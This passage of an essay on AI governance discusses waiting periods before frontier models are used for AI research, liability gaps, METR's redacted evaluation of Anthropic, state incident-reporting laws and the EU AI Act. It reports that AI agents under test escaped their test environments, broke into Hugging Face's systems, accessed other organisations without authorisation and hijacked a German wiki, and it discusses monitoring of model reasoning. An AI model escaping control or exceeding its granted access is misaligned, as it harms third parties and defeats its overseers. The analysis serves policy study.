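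Others think it does far too little. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months. The delay would be short because research would continue with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, so the wait would provide at most about a third of the time he hoped for.

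Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reached results similar to Gould and Bostock's, estimating that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Lifland's group built the model that Gould and Bostock used, which makes the agreement weaker evidence. Lifland supports the waiting period but thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China.

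Four months is little time for regulators, since the EU has just postponed its first high-risk duties by about four times as long. Binding every American company to the waiting period would also take an act of Congress, so the proposal would have to go through the same slow process it is meant to relieve. Without such a law, Anthropic has promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for this kind of research. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

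## Who answers for harm, and what regulators can see

Slow law-making would matter less if courts could already hold someone liable when an AI system causes harm. The repository's team doubts they can, a concern that closely resembles an older argument in philosophy.

### The responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) starts from the ordinary idea that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they could foresee its behaviour and had some control over it. With a conventional machine, somebody usually meets both conditions. The manufacturer of a lift, for example, decides how it responds to each button and explains this in a manual. The manufacturer is to blame if the lift departs from the manual and hurts someone, and the operator is to blame if the lift works as described but the operator misuses it.

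People are at fault for harm only if they could foresee and control it, and a learning system weakens both conditions. Its developer chooses the data and the training method but doesn't write the rules the system ends up following, so neither the developer nor the operator can foresee everything it will do. The operator may also be unable to step in, because the system acts too fast or uses too much information for a person to check. As a result, nobody has enough foresight or control to be at fault. Matthias concluded that society must either give up such machines, which he thought unrealistic, or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

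The argument relies on a stricter standard of foresight than the law usually applies. In a negligence case, a court generally asks whether a careful person would have foreseen the kind of harm that occurred, not the exact way it came about. Few people would excuse the owner of a dog that has bitten two neighbours just because he couldn't predict the third bite. A developer who knows that a medical chatbot sometimes invents drug doses is in a similar position. The gap is most serious when a system does the kind of thing that nobody had reason to expect.

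A legislature can also impose strict liability, under which a manufacturer pays for the harm a defective product causes even if nobody was careless. This doesn't solve Matthias's moral problem, but it compensates the victim.

### How much of the gap the law has closed

In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Fault-based claims therefore still depend on the separate laws of the EU's 27 member countries.

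The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A patient who lost a kidney after a misread scan would have to show that the system was defective and that the defect caused her injury, but not that anyone was careless. A court could order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if one was likely but the technology made it excessively difficult to prove. If the defect was in a model supplied by another company as a component, she could claim the whole loss from either the manufacturer or the supplier.

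The directive has large exceptions, however. Only people can claim under it, not companies, and only for certain losses, such as injury, damage to private property and destroyed personal data. Someone who loses a job offer because a hiring program discriminates has to use other laws. A manufacturer can also avoid liability by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless the country has removed this defence. The defence brings back part of Matthias's gap, since it protects companies from liability for defects that nobody could have known about.

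American law is less settled. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app after her teenage son's death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product liability claims proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The ruling came before trial and doesn't bind other courts. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any appeals court had used the case to decide whether a chatbot is a product.

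Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. A Canadian tribunal reached a similar result in 2024 without a new law. It rejected Air Canada's suggestion that the chatbot on the airline's website was responsible for its own false statement about refunds, and made the airline pay.

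The repository's claim that no comprehensive framework exists is still correct for the EU and the United States. But its conclusion that victims may have no recourse now looks too pessimistic for consumers physically injured by an AI product in Europe. It is more accurate for financial loss, discrimination and harm to businesses.

### A breach that product law doesn't reach

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model under test had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. The revised directive would not have helped Hugging Face even if it had been in force, because Hugging Face is a company. OpenAI also attributes the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it never put on the market.

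Hugging Face could still try to prove negligence, and the responsibility gap is narrower than it first appears because OpenAI had early warnings. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that an OpenAI team noticed in late May that models were reaching the open internet from their test environment. A monitoring tool raised another alert on 27 June, and staff decided the test did not need to stop. OpenAI might not have foreseen an attack on Hugging Face in particular, but it had seen models leave the test environment weeks earlier.

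The public knows about these warnings because OpenAI published them in a technical report. If the company had kept the report private, a victim would have needed a lawsuit to get the same evidence, and might not have known it existed. Fault-based liability is therefore harder to enforce when companies know much more than everyone else, which is the other concern in the repository.

### What METR saw and could not publish

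METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, now provides much better evidence of this information asymmetry than the repository's single citation. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and conducted about fifteen interviews there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice its earlier rate, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or three times.

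METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers can't check most of the reasoning. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions and to reveal that there were redactions, so the public knows roughly how much is missing. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities work, before METR had reached a conclusion.

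In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models, including the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR read a private version of the report and other internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A regulator with only the public version would probably have found it harder to reach that view.

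British MPs have since tried to see the redacted material. White (2026), who runs Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused to give the House of Commons business committee the unredacted assessment, though she accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, 4 December, that commercial secrecy was a reason not to publish the report but did not justify withholding it from a committee that would read it in confidence. He asked for a copy by 11 December.

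Anthropic's position has some justification. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, and that giving evaluators access like an employee's is meant to close the gap between what they know and what the company knows. A company that gave METR no access would have had nothing to redact, but METR has this access because Anthropic agreed to it.

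That dependence can affect what evaluators write. METR also investigated the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI gave it more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. Singh (2026) points out in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* that the agreed scope left out how well OpenAI had investigated itself and whether its planned fixes would work. METR stood by its findings but acknowledged that worry about future invitations had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about losing access.

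### What the new state laws compel

Three American states have begun to replace invitations with duties. All three laws apply to large developers of the most capable models.

| Law | What it requires | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A published safety framework, and reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | Redacted parts of the framework, the incident reports themselves, and many incidents without injuries |
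| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | A published safety framework, and incident reports within 72 hours | Incidents that the developer has not noticed |
| Illinois's SB 315, with audits from 2028 | An annual audit by an independent party | Problems that auditors have no reliable way to test for |

New York's deadline for reporting an incident is much shorter than California's, but the definition of an incident probably matters more. Under California's SB 53, a loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face breach. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A lawyer could argue either way about whether the Hugging Face breach qualifies, and it would be even easier to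 argue that the escapes in May did not.

SB 53 does cover some of what happens before release. Developers must send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The public doesn't see these summaries, because California exempts them and the incident reports from its public records law. Companies can redact their published documents to protect trade secrets or security, provided they explain the redactions as far as they can and keep the full text for five years. This is similar to METR's arrangement with Anthropic, except that the state can penalise a company that breaks the rules.

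A reporting deadline doesn't help if the developer doesn't know about the incident. In another case, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki for two months. Outside researchers discovered the takeover, not OpenAI or a regulator, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. An auditor with access to a company's logs might catch such a case earlier, so Illinois's audits are worth having alongside incident reports.

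An auditor also needs a standard to audit against. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) identifies unsolved problems at each stage of managing risk, from planning to mitigation. (Peter Slattery, a co-author, also led the work on the repository.) Most existing standards for managing AI risk date from a time when AI systems usually had one narrow purpose. A standard safety assessment starts by defining what the product is for. That is easy for a program that reads X-rays, but harder for a general-purpose model, which may both write software and give legal advice.

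Ziosi and colleagues sort problems into three groups: those that lack scientific consensus, those where AI companies' practices conflict with established risk management, and those where everyone agrees what to do but companies don't do it. An audit should work well for the last group, because the auditor can compare a company's conduct with an accepted rule. Where there is no consensus, two competent auditors could examine the same model and disagree about whether it is safe enough. Illinois could then receive a careful report each year and learn little about the actual danger. The state has until 2028 to avoid this, but scientists may not reach a consensus by then.

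### Does the EU AI Act cover internal testing?

The European Commission has stronger powers than any of the three states. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information from providers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and require a provider to fix, restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for supplying incomplete information.

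The Commission's AI Office sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding the documents they had provided voluntarily insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that formal investigations of the two companies could open as early as December, or slip to January. However, a Commission spokesperson said it had only requested information and was assessing the replies, according to Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

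The AI Act may not apply at all. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development done before a model reaches the market, and Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of models already on the market to report serious incidents. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters concludes that the breach probably falls outside the reporting rules. He calls the gap structural, because companies run their most demanding tests before release. The reporting rules may therefore not cover the most dangerous tests.

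There are arguments against applying the exemption. It does not cover testing "in real world conditions", but the accidental escape to Hugging Face's servers fits that description poorly, because the Act defines such testing as a deliberate trial outside the laboratory. A stronger argument rests on Article 55(1)(b), which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. OpenAI described the unreleased model as the main one involved, and if a model already on the market also took part, the exemption might not protect that part of the test.

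The Commission seems to have a reasonable case on risk assessment and a weak one on incident reporting, at least for models that were never released. OpenAI filed an incident report about the German wiki, but The Next Web notes that nobody has explained which obligation this fulfilled. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines of five days for cybersecurity breaches and 15 days for serious harm, but no obvious deadline for cases where a model misbehaves without doing measurable damage.

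Britain has made less progress. In a September letter published by the House of Commons (2026), the chair of its science committee asked the government what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether voluntary commitments were still enough.

### Did the companies fail, or the law?

Some critics think this attention to legal gaps lets OpenAI off too easily. Singh argues that talk of agents "going rogue" hides the company's responsibility for the conditions it created. Different teams at OpenAI had seen different parts of the problem, but the evidence did not reach people who understood it and could stop the test. The company could also monitor models' written reasoning but was not doing so at the time. According to its own later tests, this monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

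This account of the breach is convincing because OpenAI could have prevented it without a new statute, and Article 2(8) did not force anyone to continue a test after a warning. The account is also a reason not to treat every AI accident as a governance failure in the repository's sense, since a company can break a good rule or ignore common sense in any legal system.

But even if the company failed, the law may also have failed. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, agree that OpenAI's controls were inadequate. They want rules for development because companies are racing one another, and because a better test environment can't guarantee that a more capable model will stay inside it. Their approach would give outsiders a say before damage occurs.

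A reporting duty might have helped in this case. If OpenAI had been required to report any escape from a test environment within 15 days, even a harmless one, a regulator would have received a report on the late-May escape by about mid-June, weeks before the company disclosed the breach. The regulator might not have acted on the report, especially if it was one of thousands. MacCarthy and Beier cite a report that the companies are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their experiments went wrong. To be useful, a reporting duty would need to distinguish an agent that opens the wrong web page from one that attacks another company.

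### What disclosure can cost

Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, wants the law to require companies to publish what engineers asked their agents to do and what the agents did. Detailed records would help outsiders check a company's account, but they could also teach attackers how to repeat the intrusion. Anthropic's worry about speeding up its rivals is also partly a safety worry if one thinks AI is already advancing too fast.

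These are good reasons not to publish everything, but much weaker reasons not to tell a regulator. A company could send the full record to a secure agency and publish a shorter account once it had fixed the weakness. An agency that collected the secrets of every leading AI company would be an obvious target for spies, so it would need good security. It would also need staff who understand the material. A parliamentary committee is probably not the best place for the most sensitive parts of the record.

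Sacks's objection to Amodei's plan, that compliance costs favour large firms, applies to disclosure rules too. The state laws reduce this problem by concentrating their duties on large developers. SB 53, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a small company with a very capable model escapes most of them. But if Anthropic is right that its redacted evidence would help other developers, publishing it would weaken the largest firms. Whether a disclosure law favours large companies therefore depends on how much paperwork it requires and who gets to read the results.
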